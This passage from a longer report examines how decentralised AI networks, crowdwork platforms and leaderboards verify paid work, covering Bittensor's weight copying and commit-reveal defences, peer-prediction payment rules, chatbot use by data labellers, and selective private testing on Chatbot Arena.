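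But a false flag would cost an honest worker a week's pay. At 0.32 audits a day and a false-flag rate of 0.9%, this would happen about once a year. Appeals could correct some of these errors.

The rate at which this kind of audit wrongly flags honest workers is still unknown. Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet, a live network whose operator says it reruns jobs and holds earnings for seven days. Sixteen used settings meant to make the output repeatable, and within each of two models those answers matched word for word. But all 32 requests ran on machines labelled as the same type of GPU, so the test didn't cover the differences between chips that make AI work hard to check. The calculations also assume that auditors don't collude with the workers they audit.

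## Checking that judges judge for themselves

An auditor can check a calculation by repeating it, but can't use that method to check whether a summary is clear or a chatbot's answer is helpful. A network that buys such work has to pay judges to evaluate it, and then check that they actually do. Bittensor, the network behind several of the training runs above, pays its judges partly for agreeing with each other, and some of them found that the surest way to agree was to copy other judges' evaluations.

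### How Bittensor pays its judges

Bittensor is a collection of markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. Miners receive 41% of each subnet's new tokens, validators and their backers share another 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

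Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network combines validators' scores, called weights. A validator's influence depends on its stake, including tokens that other people have delegated to it. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and lowers any higher score to that level.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60. Validators with 60% of the stake gave it at least 0.12, so 0.12 becomes the consensus, and the network cuts the third score from 0.60 to 0.12. The miner's total, weighted by stake, drops from 0.232 to 0.112. The third validator also earns less for overrating the miner.

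This rule should stop a minority of validators from enriching their own miners if honest validators hold most of the stake. It works less well when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators with 60% of the stake could keep that share if their scores were uniform and honest miners deserved 60% of the rewards. When the validators' scores varied widely, honest miners had to deserve 73%. Manipulation is therefore easiest to hide in the most subjective work, which is the kind the system was built for.

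Another Bittensor page, also called *Yuma Consensus*, describes the ideal validator as one whose evaluations "predict the eventual convergence of other validators' evaluations". A validator can earn extra by spotting a good miner early, but only if the others later agree. A validator who is right when those holding most of the stake are wrong earns less than one who shares their mistake.

### Copying the consensus

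Bittensor publishes validators' scores so that anyone can check the payments. A validator can therefore skip the evaluation and submit scores based on everyone else's, a practice known as weight copying.

Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers earned more per token of stake than any single honest validator. Honest validators' scores differ a little, while a copier can submit the stake-weighted median. If three honest validators with equal stakes rate a miner 8, 10 and 13, the consensus is 10 and two of them miss it. A copier who submits 10 matches it exactly without testing anything. Higher returns also attract more backers, which gives the copier more influence over later scores.

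Some copiers had a more sympathetic motive. Taostats' *Weight Copying*, from a site that publishes Bittensor data, explains that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator needs good returns to attract stake, but it needs stake before it can evaluate those miners. Copying lets it earn returns until it has enough stake to do so.

The damage grows with the copiers' share of the stake. Once they hold more than half and all submit the previous consensus, the consensus can't change. Miners then keep the same score and income whether they improve or stop working, and honest validators who notice the difference disagree with the consensus. The public record would still show excellent agreement. On Idena, operators held the keys of distinct people, so those people weren't independent. Bittensor's validators can keep their own keys and still not judge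 independently, because they can copy the consensus.

Copiers are hard to define. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the network's developer, tries defining one validator as a copy of another if its scores stay close to the other's earlier scores. By that test, two validators whose scores rise and fall in turn can each be a copy of the other. An honest validator with a slow connection also looks like a copier, and someone could briefly publish a wide range of scores to make everyone who published later look like one. Opentensor therefore set out to make copying unprofitable instead of identifying copiers.

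### What two years of payments show

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) report what they believe is the first large study of Bittensor's payments. They collected 6,664,830 daily records from all 64 subnets then active, covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. Each record gives a wallet's stake, its reward and a performance score. For each subnet, they calculated the correlations between these three figures.

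| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | about 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | about 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | about 0.10 to 0.30 |

A correlation of 1 means that two figures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one figure that the other accounts for. By this measure, stake accounts for 64% to 90% of the variation in validators' rewards, while performance accounts for 1% to 9% of the variation in miners' rewards. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth far more than quality.

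The validators' figures mostly result from the payment formula, which multiplies a validator's influence by its stake. If two validators submit identical scores and one has ten times the stake, the one with more stake earns ten times as much, whether both did the work or neither did.

For miners, the problem is that the performance score, which Bittensor calls "trust", measures whether validators agreed about a miner. It is the share of the miner's total that remains after high scores are cut. In the example above, trust is 0.112/0.232, or 48%, because one validator was too generous. A poor miner has a trust of 100% if every validator gives it the same tiny score. Trust could therefore be only weakly related to reward even if every validator were honest and accurate.

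The link between miners' stake and reward is more puzzling. Lui and Sun write that a miner's own stake drives its earnings, but the formula in their appendix counts only the validators' stake. Earnings may instead drive stake, since successful miners build up stake when they leave their earnings in the network.

None of these correlations can reveal copying, because a copier agrees with the consensus and gets paid for it, just as an honest validator with good judgement does. A change in the rules would be more informative. The data include December 2024, when Bittensor launched an improved system for hiding scores, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. If validators who had tracked the consensus closely lost income on the subnets that adopted the system, and other validators didn't, that would be evidence of copying.

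The study's findings on concentration are stronger. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. That figure includes miners, who need no stake, but among validators alone the top 1% still held an average of 65%. The protection against inflated scores depends on an honest majority, and in more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets could together have formed a majority.

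Lui and Sun recommend ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which in their simulations raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2% to about 20%. A rich holder could respond by dividing its stake among more wallets, the usual Sybil problem. (Both researchers work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.)

### Sealing the scores

Bittensor's main defence is commit-reveal, in which validators submit sealed scores that the network opens later. In the original version, a validator published a digital fingerprint of its scores combined with a random number, then revealed the scores and the number after a deadline. The fingerprint hid the scores and prevented the validator from changing them. The random number made identical scores produce different fingerprints, so a copier could not recognise scores from fingerprints it had seen before.

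That version was flawed because validators opened their own scores, so they could wait for the others and then decide whether revealing theirs would help or hurt them. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the network now encrypts the scores with a time lock. The scores open automatically when Drand, an outside network that publishes random values on a fixed schedule, releases the key. Even the validator who submitted them can't open them early or hold them back.

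Bittensor's commit reveal feature hides scores for about 72 minutes at its default setting, according to *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*. That document describes the feature as on for new subnets, but the *Commit Reveal* guide describes it as off by default.

Opentensor tested the idea in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* by adding a simulated copier to real records from 30 subnets, covering just under two days in May 2024. The copier held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed its return per token below the median validator's. The delay needed was only 1.2 hours on five of these subnets, but almost 23 hours on two. On the other ten, no delay Opentensor tried was long enough. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024), a poster on the same experiment, reports that delays of up to 18 hours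 lowered the copier's relative return by 0 to 11%, depending on the subnet.

Copying remained worthwhile even for copiers who fell below the median. A token holder who doesn't want to evaluate miners can instead back an honest validator, which keeps 18% of the proceeds by default. If the validator earns $100, the backer gets $82. A copier with the same stake would have earned about $95, even on the subnets where sealing worked best. Opentensor found no subnet where copying paid less than backing someone else, and expected copiers to remain.

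The comparison with honest work also ignores what that work costs. Evaluating miners costs roughly the same whatever the validator's stake. Suppose it costs $500 a month and copying lowers income by 5%. A validator that would earn $100,000 a month honestly loses $5,000 by copying to save $500, so it should do the work, while one that would earn $1,000 loses only $50 for the same saving. Sealing therefore deters small validators only if copying lowers their income by a much larger percentage. The experiment may also have understated the advantage of copying, because some of the validators used to calculate the median could have been copiers.

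Sealing fails where scores hardly change, because old scores are then as good as new ones. Bittensor concedes that in such cases "nothing can prevent weight copying" and advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement from miners. That advice is reasonable for a research contest, but less suited to a service whose customers want the same reliable quality every day. The owner of such a service would be changing the product to make the judges easier to police.

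With longer delays, however, new miners wait longer for their scores to count, and the network may remove them for poor performance before it has opened any of those scores.

About six weeks after publishing that experiment, Opentensor proposed a further penalty in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024). It changes how quickly a validator's claim on a miner's success grows, so that the first validators to notice a change gain more. On eight subnets, the penalty shortened the delay needed to make copying less profitable than honest validation, in two cases from 15 scoring rounds to 7. The results omit subnets where neither measure was enough. In a simulation with four miners, the penalty cut the copier's share by about a quarter when a miner's quality jumped sharply. When the jump was small, the penalty cut the share by 6% at first but helped the copier from the eighth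 round on.

Evidence from the live network is thin. The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports a statement by TrustedStake, a staking platform, that the gap in returns between copiers and other validators is now "negligible". TrustedStake gave no figures, credited its own software as well as the network's defences, and was advertising for investors at the time. Even if the gap is close to zero, copiers still make more profit because they don't pay for evaluation.

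### Why checking doesn't pay when errors are rare

Besides copying, judges can avoid the work of judging by approving everything. Luu and colleagues described the underlying problem, the verifier's dilemma, in a 2015 paper on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. Ethereum's miners were supposed to check each other's blocks by rerunning the programs in them. They weren't paid for this, and a miner who skipped it got a head start on the next block. Miners were therefore tempted to skip checking when the programs took long to run, and if most did, a false result could be accepted. The paper proposed limiting how much checking any block could require, so that miners would gain very little by skipping it.

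The dilemma gets worse as errors become rarer. Suppose checking an answer costs a validator one cent, and letting a wrong one through costs it $2. If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, checking them all costs $10 and saves $2, so the validator stops checking. If miners cheat whenever nobody is checking, errors then rise until checking saves as much as it costs, which happens here at five wrong answers per 1,000. To push the error rate lower, the network has to make checking cheaper or missed errors more expensive for the validator.

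On Bittensor, a validator who misses an error loses money only if it disagrees with the other validators. If they all miss the error, none of them loses money, so the penalty gives them no reason to start checking again. Hidden test tasks would help, because they give validators errors to find even when the miners are honest. Opentensor suggested such tasks for catching collusion but left the idea for future work.

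### Paying for agreement that chance can't explain

Tests require the payer to already know the answers. When the payer doesn't know them, it can use peer prediction, a family of payment rules that use one rater's answers to assess another's.

Paying raters only for agreement doesn't ensure that they judge for themselves. Suppose two raters independently label items safe or unsafe, and each is right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Two raters who always answer "safe" without looking agree on 100%.

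Paying raters for agreement also discourages conscientious raters from reporting problems. Because most items are safe and either rater may be wrong, a rater who judges an item unsafe can expect the other to agree only 38% of the time, and would be paid more often for answering "safe".

To get around this, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 using each rater's answer to predict the other's, and paying the rater according to how accurate the prediction was. In the example, an answer of "unsafe" implies a 38% chance that the other rater also says "unsafe", while an answer of "safe" implies 22%. If the payment is $1 minus the squared error of the prediction, and the other rater is honest, a rater who judges an item unsafe can expect slightly more for saying so (about 76 cents) than for hiding it (about 74 cents).

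But if both raters always say "safe", they get about 95 cents each, compared with an average of 81 cents for the honest pair. The payer also has to know in advance how common unsafe items are and how accurate the raters tend to be.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh dealt with raters who always give the same answer by subtracting how often two raters match on different items from how often they match on the same item. In the example, each honest rater says "safe" 74% of the time, so two honest raters' answers on unrelated items match 61.5% of the time by chance (0.74² + 0.26²). Their answers on the same item match 68% of the time, so honest work scores 6.5 percentage points. Two raters who always say "safe" match 100% of the time in both cases and score zero. A rater who always says "safe" also scores zero on average when paired with an honest one.

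In general, if a share p of items is safe and each rater is right with probability a, honest work earns

2p(1 − p)(2a − 1)².

The reward shrinks as problems become rarer, which is another form of the verifier's dilemma. If judging an item costs a rater 5 cents, the payer has to put at least 77 cents on each comparison when 90% of items are safe, and about $7 when 99% are. Payments also vary a great deal by chance, because a single comparison can bring a gain, a loss or nothing. In this example, an honest rater would have to judge more than 400 items before the average payment was two standard errors above zero.

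*Weight Copying in Bittensor* outlines a more general version of this scheme, by Shnayder and colleagues, as an option for work with no checkable answer. Opentensor did not test that version, and noted that Bittensor's circumstances are unusual because the same validators take part round after round and divide a fixed pool worth millions of dollars a month.

### Why copying and collusion still work

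Subtracting chance agreement removes the profit from a constant answer, but copying remains profitable because copied answers vary just as honest ones do. If the second rater copies the first rater's honest answers, their answers match on every shared item and on 61.5% of pairs of different items, which leaves 38.5 points, nearly six times what two honest raters earn. Sealing answers prevents copying from a public record, but it can't prevent two raters from sharing answers privately or one person from operating both accounts.

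Two raters can also collude without doing the work, for example by agreeing to call an item unsafe if it is longer than average. If half the items are long, their answers match on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items, for a score of 50 points. The payment rule rewards answers based on the same feature of an item, whether that feature is its safety or its length.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. In 2014 Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams published a repeated online game in which players privately saw some information and were asked to report it. When a peer-prediction rule set the payments, players learned to coordinate on answers unrelated to what they had seen. Without that rule, most players consistently told the truth. The rule gave players a reason to be dishonest that they otherwise lacked. They weren't avoiding effort, because obtaining the information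 took none.

Faltings, Jurca, Pu and Tran reported better results the same year with a bonus called the Peer Truth Serum, which pays workers more for agreeing on an unexpected answer than on a common one. Workers on an online labour platform gave more accurate answers with the bonus, and it corrected biases that many of them shared. The two experiments suggest that such rules can improve the work of people who have not learned to coordinate. Bittensor's validators are more like the players in the repeated game, because they interact repeatedly and can study the published results.

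Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that peer prediction can't rule out lazy agreement whenever raters can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as length. They also compared it with a simpler scheme for payers who can get a few trusted evaluations. The payer checks a random sample of each rater's answers against the trusted ones and pays a flat rate for the rest. In their model, this scheme gave stronger incentives for honest work than a large class of peer-prediction rules and needed fewer trusted evaluations.

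## Paying for labelled data

AI developers pay people to label data, such as by marking what a photo shows, writing a sample answer, or choosing the better of two chatbot replies. To check the work, buyers have long mixed in hidden test tasks and compared workers' answers with each other. These checks date from when a sensible answer almost certainly came from a person, but since late 2022 workers have been able to get one from a chatbot in seconds.

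### What each check can show

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, buyers pay per item, so workers earn more by finishing faster. Someone paid $1 for a summary that takes four minutes earns $15 an hour, but can earn $60 an hour by having a chatbot write it in one minute. Companies that recruit specialists for AI developers often pay by the hour. An hourly worker earns nothing extra by finishing early but can still use a chatbot to save effort, and the buyer has to check that the worker actually worked the hours billed.

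Buyers combine several checks, each of which tests something different.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | The answers match ones the buyer already had | Whether the worker or a chatbot produced them |
| Agreement between workers | Several accounts gave the same answer | Whether they judged separately |
| Identity check | A real person opened the account | Who does the work |
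| Time tracking | Somebody was at the computer | Whether they paid attention |
| Approval history | Earlier buyers accepted the work | Whether those buyers looked closely |

None of them directly tests whether an answer is the worker's own judgement.

### Hidden locations on Mechanical Turk

In the summer of 2018, researchers who ran surveys on MTurk noticed a sudden rise in nonsense answers, and many suspected bots. A team of political scientists reviewed its own surveys since 2013, which covered nearly 25,000 people and were open only to workers in the United States. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about a fifth of respondents were abroad or using a server that hid their location. The share had already been over 15% in April 2015. The surveys also required an approval rating of at least 95%, but this did not keep these respondents out.

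In a survey that September, 48% of the people hiding their location failed at least one of five quality checks, compared with 9% of those with ordinary American connections. The team found little sign of bots. Ahler, Roush and Sood ran three surveys between 2018 and 2020 and also found no "bot epidemic", but they judged 25 to 35% of their data dubious in quality.

The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) suggested that hardship in Venezuela explained some of the false locations. Litman, who investigated the trade in survey accounts, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that apparent bots were usually people abroad with weak English who wanted to earn money.

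The political scientists then tried blocking suspicious connections before a survey began. They turned away 85 of 406 people and offered an appeal, which nobody used. They took the lack of appeals as a sign that they had wrongly blocked few people. But someone who has lost a dollar or two has little reason to appeal, and more than half of the people who hid their location in the September survey had passed all five quality checks.

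### Summaries written with ChatGPT

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal in about 100 words. 44 workers wrote 46 summaries. To judge whether a worker or ChatGPT had written each one, the researchers trained a program on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study. In tests, it told the two apart at least 97% of the time.

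The program attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) to ChatGPT at its normal setting and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. Keystroke records supported the result, since the stricter setting flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely by hand.

The range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice of setting. Because there were so few summaries, sampling error widens it to between 20% and 61%. The researchers had also picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they acknowledged that other tasks might give different results. One task was not enough to support their broader conclusion that machines already produced much of the text collected from online workers.

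### Spam and borrowed accounts

In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported from internal documents that spam had overrun a programme in which Scale AI, a large labelling company, supplied experts to train Google's AI. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024, and former contractors said that many of them still got paid. A former manager said that nobody checked whether workers had the degrees clients asked for, and that another department once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team.

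Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers. This implies there was spam to remove, so the dispute is mainly about how much got through. Inc.'s account gives no rate, and the figure of 800 is hard to interpret without the size of the workforce.

Identity checks have produced a market in accounts that have already passed them. Outlier, a Scale AI company, pays labellers different rates depending on their country. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people in low-wage countries look for accounts registered in Europe or North America. The registered owner may let somebody else do the work and split the pay. One Kenyan worker said a Canadian owner gave him half. As on Idena, where operators paid real people to pass the puzzles, the account is tied to a real person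 but someone else controls it.

The number of advertisements probably overstates the trade, since some sellers are frauds. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one of them $100 and received no account. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man who managed a team of workers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts.

How much this harms the buyer depends on what it wanted. A correct solution to a maths problem is worth the same whether it comes from Toronto or Nairobi, but an opinion sold as Canadian is worth less to the buyer if it comes from Nairobi.

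### How common AI answers are now

The largest direct measurement of AI use by paid participants comes from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 volunteers with their records of 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time.

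Yet 68% of the workers had used it on a submission at least once. Twenty-one of them, or 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Asking workers about their habits therefore gives much higher figures than counting submissions. In a survey that Stanford GSB describes, about a third of Prolific workers said they had used AI on open-ended questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a survey of 1,201 Prolific workers in Germany, 6% said they used it to produce answers and 73% said they didn't use it.

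The 1% figure could be too low, because the histories covered only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the volunteers regularly used other AI services too. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all the volunteers used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Rates of suspected AI use differ far more between platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated pasting of outside text, and asked respondents whether they had used it. They suspected 4 of 50 respondents on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). Two in five of the MTurk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. Agreement between their answers would have given a buyer little evidence that the answers were correct.

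Xu and Malkin also tested two ways to discourage AI use. When they asked Prolific workers not to use it, suspected cases fell from four to none, a drop small enough to be due to chance. When they blocked pasting on MTurk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29% of respondents gave useless answers instead.

These figures concern people who get help from a chatbot. Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves are a separate problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of quality checks. Prolific's researchers then looked for such programs in live surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk. In an earlier trial, their detector caught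 all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and that outsiders couldn't test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that he withheld his code. They argue that passing a set of checks doesn't show that a program could maintain an account on a well-policed platform. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

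Most of this evidence comes from surveys, but for the companies that supply data to AI developers, it is largely anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms used AI, but gave no numbers.

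### Why AI-written labels look accurate

Suppose a buyer wants to know what share of people find a joke offensive, and the true figure is 60%. Ten honest raters will split roughly six to four. If all ten ask the same chatbot, they will probably all give the same answer, perhaps "offensive". The buyer will see this agreement and conclude that the label is unusually reliable. If only 30% of raters use the chatbot and it answers "offensive", the measured share is still 72% instead of 60%.

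Gold questions can make this worse. If the buyer uses the joke as a test question and treats the majority view as the right answer, the chatbot always passes, while an honest rater fails 40% of the time. The buyer may then remove honest raters whose opinions it was paying to collect.

People who rely on chatbots are often careless about the rest of the task. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot they tried got it right. They think the suspected AI users used chatbots for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Simple test questions therefore still catch some of them, but would miss anyone who gave the chatbot the whole task.

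This can happen even when workers are honest. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 workers, some saw an AI model's suggested labels before giving their own. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade AI models, scores on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores rose because the labels had become more like the models' own output, not because the models had improved.

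Paying workers for agreement would reward labels copied from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to score workers only on the information they add beyond what an AI model could supply. For example, if two workers separately mark the same few jokes as exceptions to the chatbot's view, their agreement is evidence of human judgement. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but the paper leaves the problem of separating cheating from useful collaboration with AI to future work.

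### When an AI label is good enough

Some buyers need only a correct answer. Veselovsky and colleagues cite early studies in which AI models labelled text better than online workers, and in one case better than experts, though the models did poorly on other tasks. If a company wants to know which photos show a stop sign, a worker who uses AI and labels them correctly has supplied what it needed. The company has paid a person's rate for labels a model could have produced, but the fault lies in the contract, which set that rate for work that didn't need a person.

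For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about online workers' use of AI. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not told them not to. Velutharambath and colleagues are less concerned about AI help in factual tasks than in studies of people's own judgements or behaviour.

By that standard, much of the AI use on Prolific was a problem. In 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, AI supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or preference. The researchers usually couldn't see whether a study had banned AI, so the 1% doesn't measure how often workers broke the rules. Workers were paid in all 60 cases with a visible ban and a payment decision.

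A buyer also needs some human labels to check whether the AI's labels are as good. If the people supplying the human labels used the same AI, the AI's labels will appear to be as good even if they are worse.

### Workers accused of using AI

The share of a detector's accusations that are false depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90% of assisted submissions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. At the 1% rate on Prolific, 10,000 submissions include 100 assisted ones. The detector flags 90 of these and 198 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of its accusations are false. At the 84% rate on MTurk, fewer than one in 200 accusations would be false. Prolific's trial of its own detector included only 124 people, too few to rule out a 2% error rate.

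Commercial detectors of AI text have a poor record. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave one ten ChatGPT summaries, it recognised six. Landymore reports that Scale AI advised supervisors to use such a tool. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids people reviewing other contractors' work from using any detector, because "they are not reliable", and tells them to judge the overall pattern instead.

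People can also misjudge which answers came from AI. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had noticed AI answers. Of these, 28 cited an AI-like style and 28 cited unusually fast work. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others. Their median was about ten minutes, compared with six, although the difference could be due to chance. Very fast work may be a good reason to doubt an answer, but it isn't good evidence of AI use.

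Based on such signs, 17 of the 44 researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. Workers can lose far more than the fees from a few rejected tasks, because many researchers, including Xu and Malkin, accepted only people with an approval rate above 98%. Three wrongful rejections would bring someone with 100 approved tasks down to 97.1% and shut them out of all work with that requirement.

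The document Cox obtained also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because workers could use the explanations to hide AI use better. Helium kept its detection code secret for the same reason. An accused worker then has no specific claim to answer. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found Scale AI spreadsheets that labelled some workers as cheats and listed others as "mistakenly banned". Scale AI's documents also called for removing or refusing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, according to Landymore. Honest workers there could lose their income without being accused of cheating.

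Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected of cheating. This protects honest participants at a small cost, since researchers can pay for a doubtful answer and still leave it out, but it does nothing to deter future cheating.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies. With the detector in the example, an honest worker would get about two flags in 100 submissions, while someone who used AI for half of them would get about 46. If the platform acted only after ten flags, an honest worker would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching that threshold. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, because a person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly.

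### Pay and effort

In a labour study cited by Futurism, about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year. The measurements don't show a simple link between low pay and shortcuts, though low pay may well tempt people to take them. Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour on both MTurk and Prolific, and suspected ten times as many people on MTurk. On Prolific, better-paid submissions were more likely to involve AI, perhaps because the work was harder.

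Higher pay deters cheating only if workers who cheat might lose it. Raising the price of a summary from $1 to $2 doubles what a worker earns for it with or without a chatbot, and using the chatbot still saves three minutes. On Prolific, buyers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest, so workers risked almost nothing by using AI.

In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Outlier workers said they had to sit repeated unpaid interviews with an AI to qualify for certain assignments. An hour of interviews before five paid hours would lower the real hourly rate by a sixth. The workers also said that software capable of taking screenshots monitored them constantly. A source at Scale AI said the software was meant to pay people accurately, not to watch them.

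Account checks also burden honest workers, who have to hand over personal records. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices* reports at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor after a data breach. The breach allegedly exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial scans and screenshots of their computers.

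## Paying for AI evaluation and red-teaming

AI developers also rely on outsiders to test finished models. Evaluation means scoring a model, for example by the share of questions it answers correctly or by how often people prefer its answers to another model's. Red-teaming means looking for ways to make a model fail, such as a prompt that gets it to give dangerous instructions. Some outsiders do this work for a fee, and others do it for prizes or a place on a public ranking.

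A red-teaming claim is usually easier to check than an evaluation score. Someone who reports a failure can supply the input that caused it, and the developer can enter the same input and see whether the model fails again. Checking a score requires repeating the evaluation. Confirming that people prefer one model 55% of the time, to within two percentage points, takes about 2,400 votes, as many as the original measurement needed.

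Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt may not be enough to reveal a failure. If a failure occurs in 5% of attempts, the developer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A program can make them in minutes, but somebody still has to judge whether the failure is new and estimate the harm. Judging whether it is new requires knowing the earlier reports and deciding whether two differently worded ones describe the same flaw.

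### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. The voters are unpaid. AI companies compete for a high rank, which the press and the industry take very seriously.

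*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

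Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four rival models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference was within the margin of error. It was, since each score could be off by about 21 points either way. But a company can benefit from that error by entering identical copies and keeping the highest score. On average, it gains about 6 points with two copies, about 17 with 10, and more than 20 with 27.

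Gains of this kind shrink as new votes come in. Arena put the effect at about 11 points for a company that runs 50 tests and collects 3,000 votes, and said it then falls towards zero. It also objected to the much larger gains simulated by Singh and colleagues, whose paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Arena is right that these figures depend on how different the simulation assumes the versions are, so they are poor evidence of what happened on the site.

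Real differences between versions are harder to dismiss. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. Further votes might not close that gap. Arena thinks a good benchmark should help a company find its best version. Singh and colleagues worry that the company finds the version best suited to Arena's voters, which may be no better at anything else.

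They have some evidence for this. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. That objection is slightly overstated, because the ArenaHard and Arena rankings correlate closely, but the experiment doesn't show how much any company gained on the real leaderboard.

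Companies with many models on the site also collect more of this data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts secret. Together these come to 38.6%, so most of this dispute is about which models count as open.

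In its first public response, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer and blogger Willison was disappointed because the response didn't address part of the criticism. A company can test 27 versions, release the one with the highest score, and still comply with that policy.

The published score may also belong to a slightly different model. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says this may be because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that users couldn't get.

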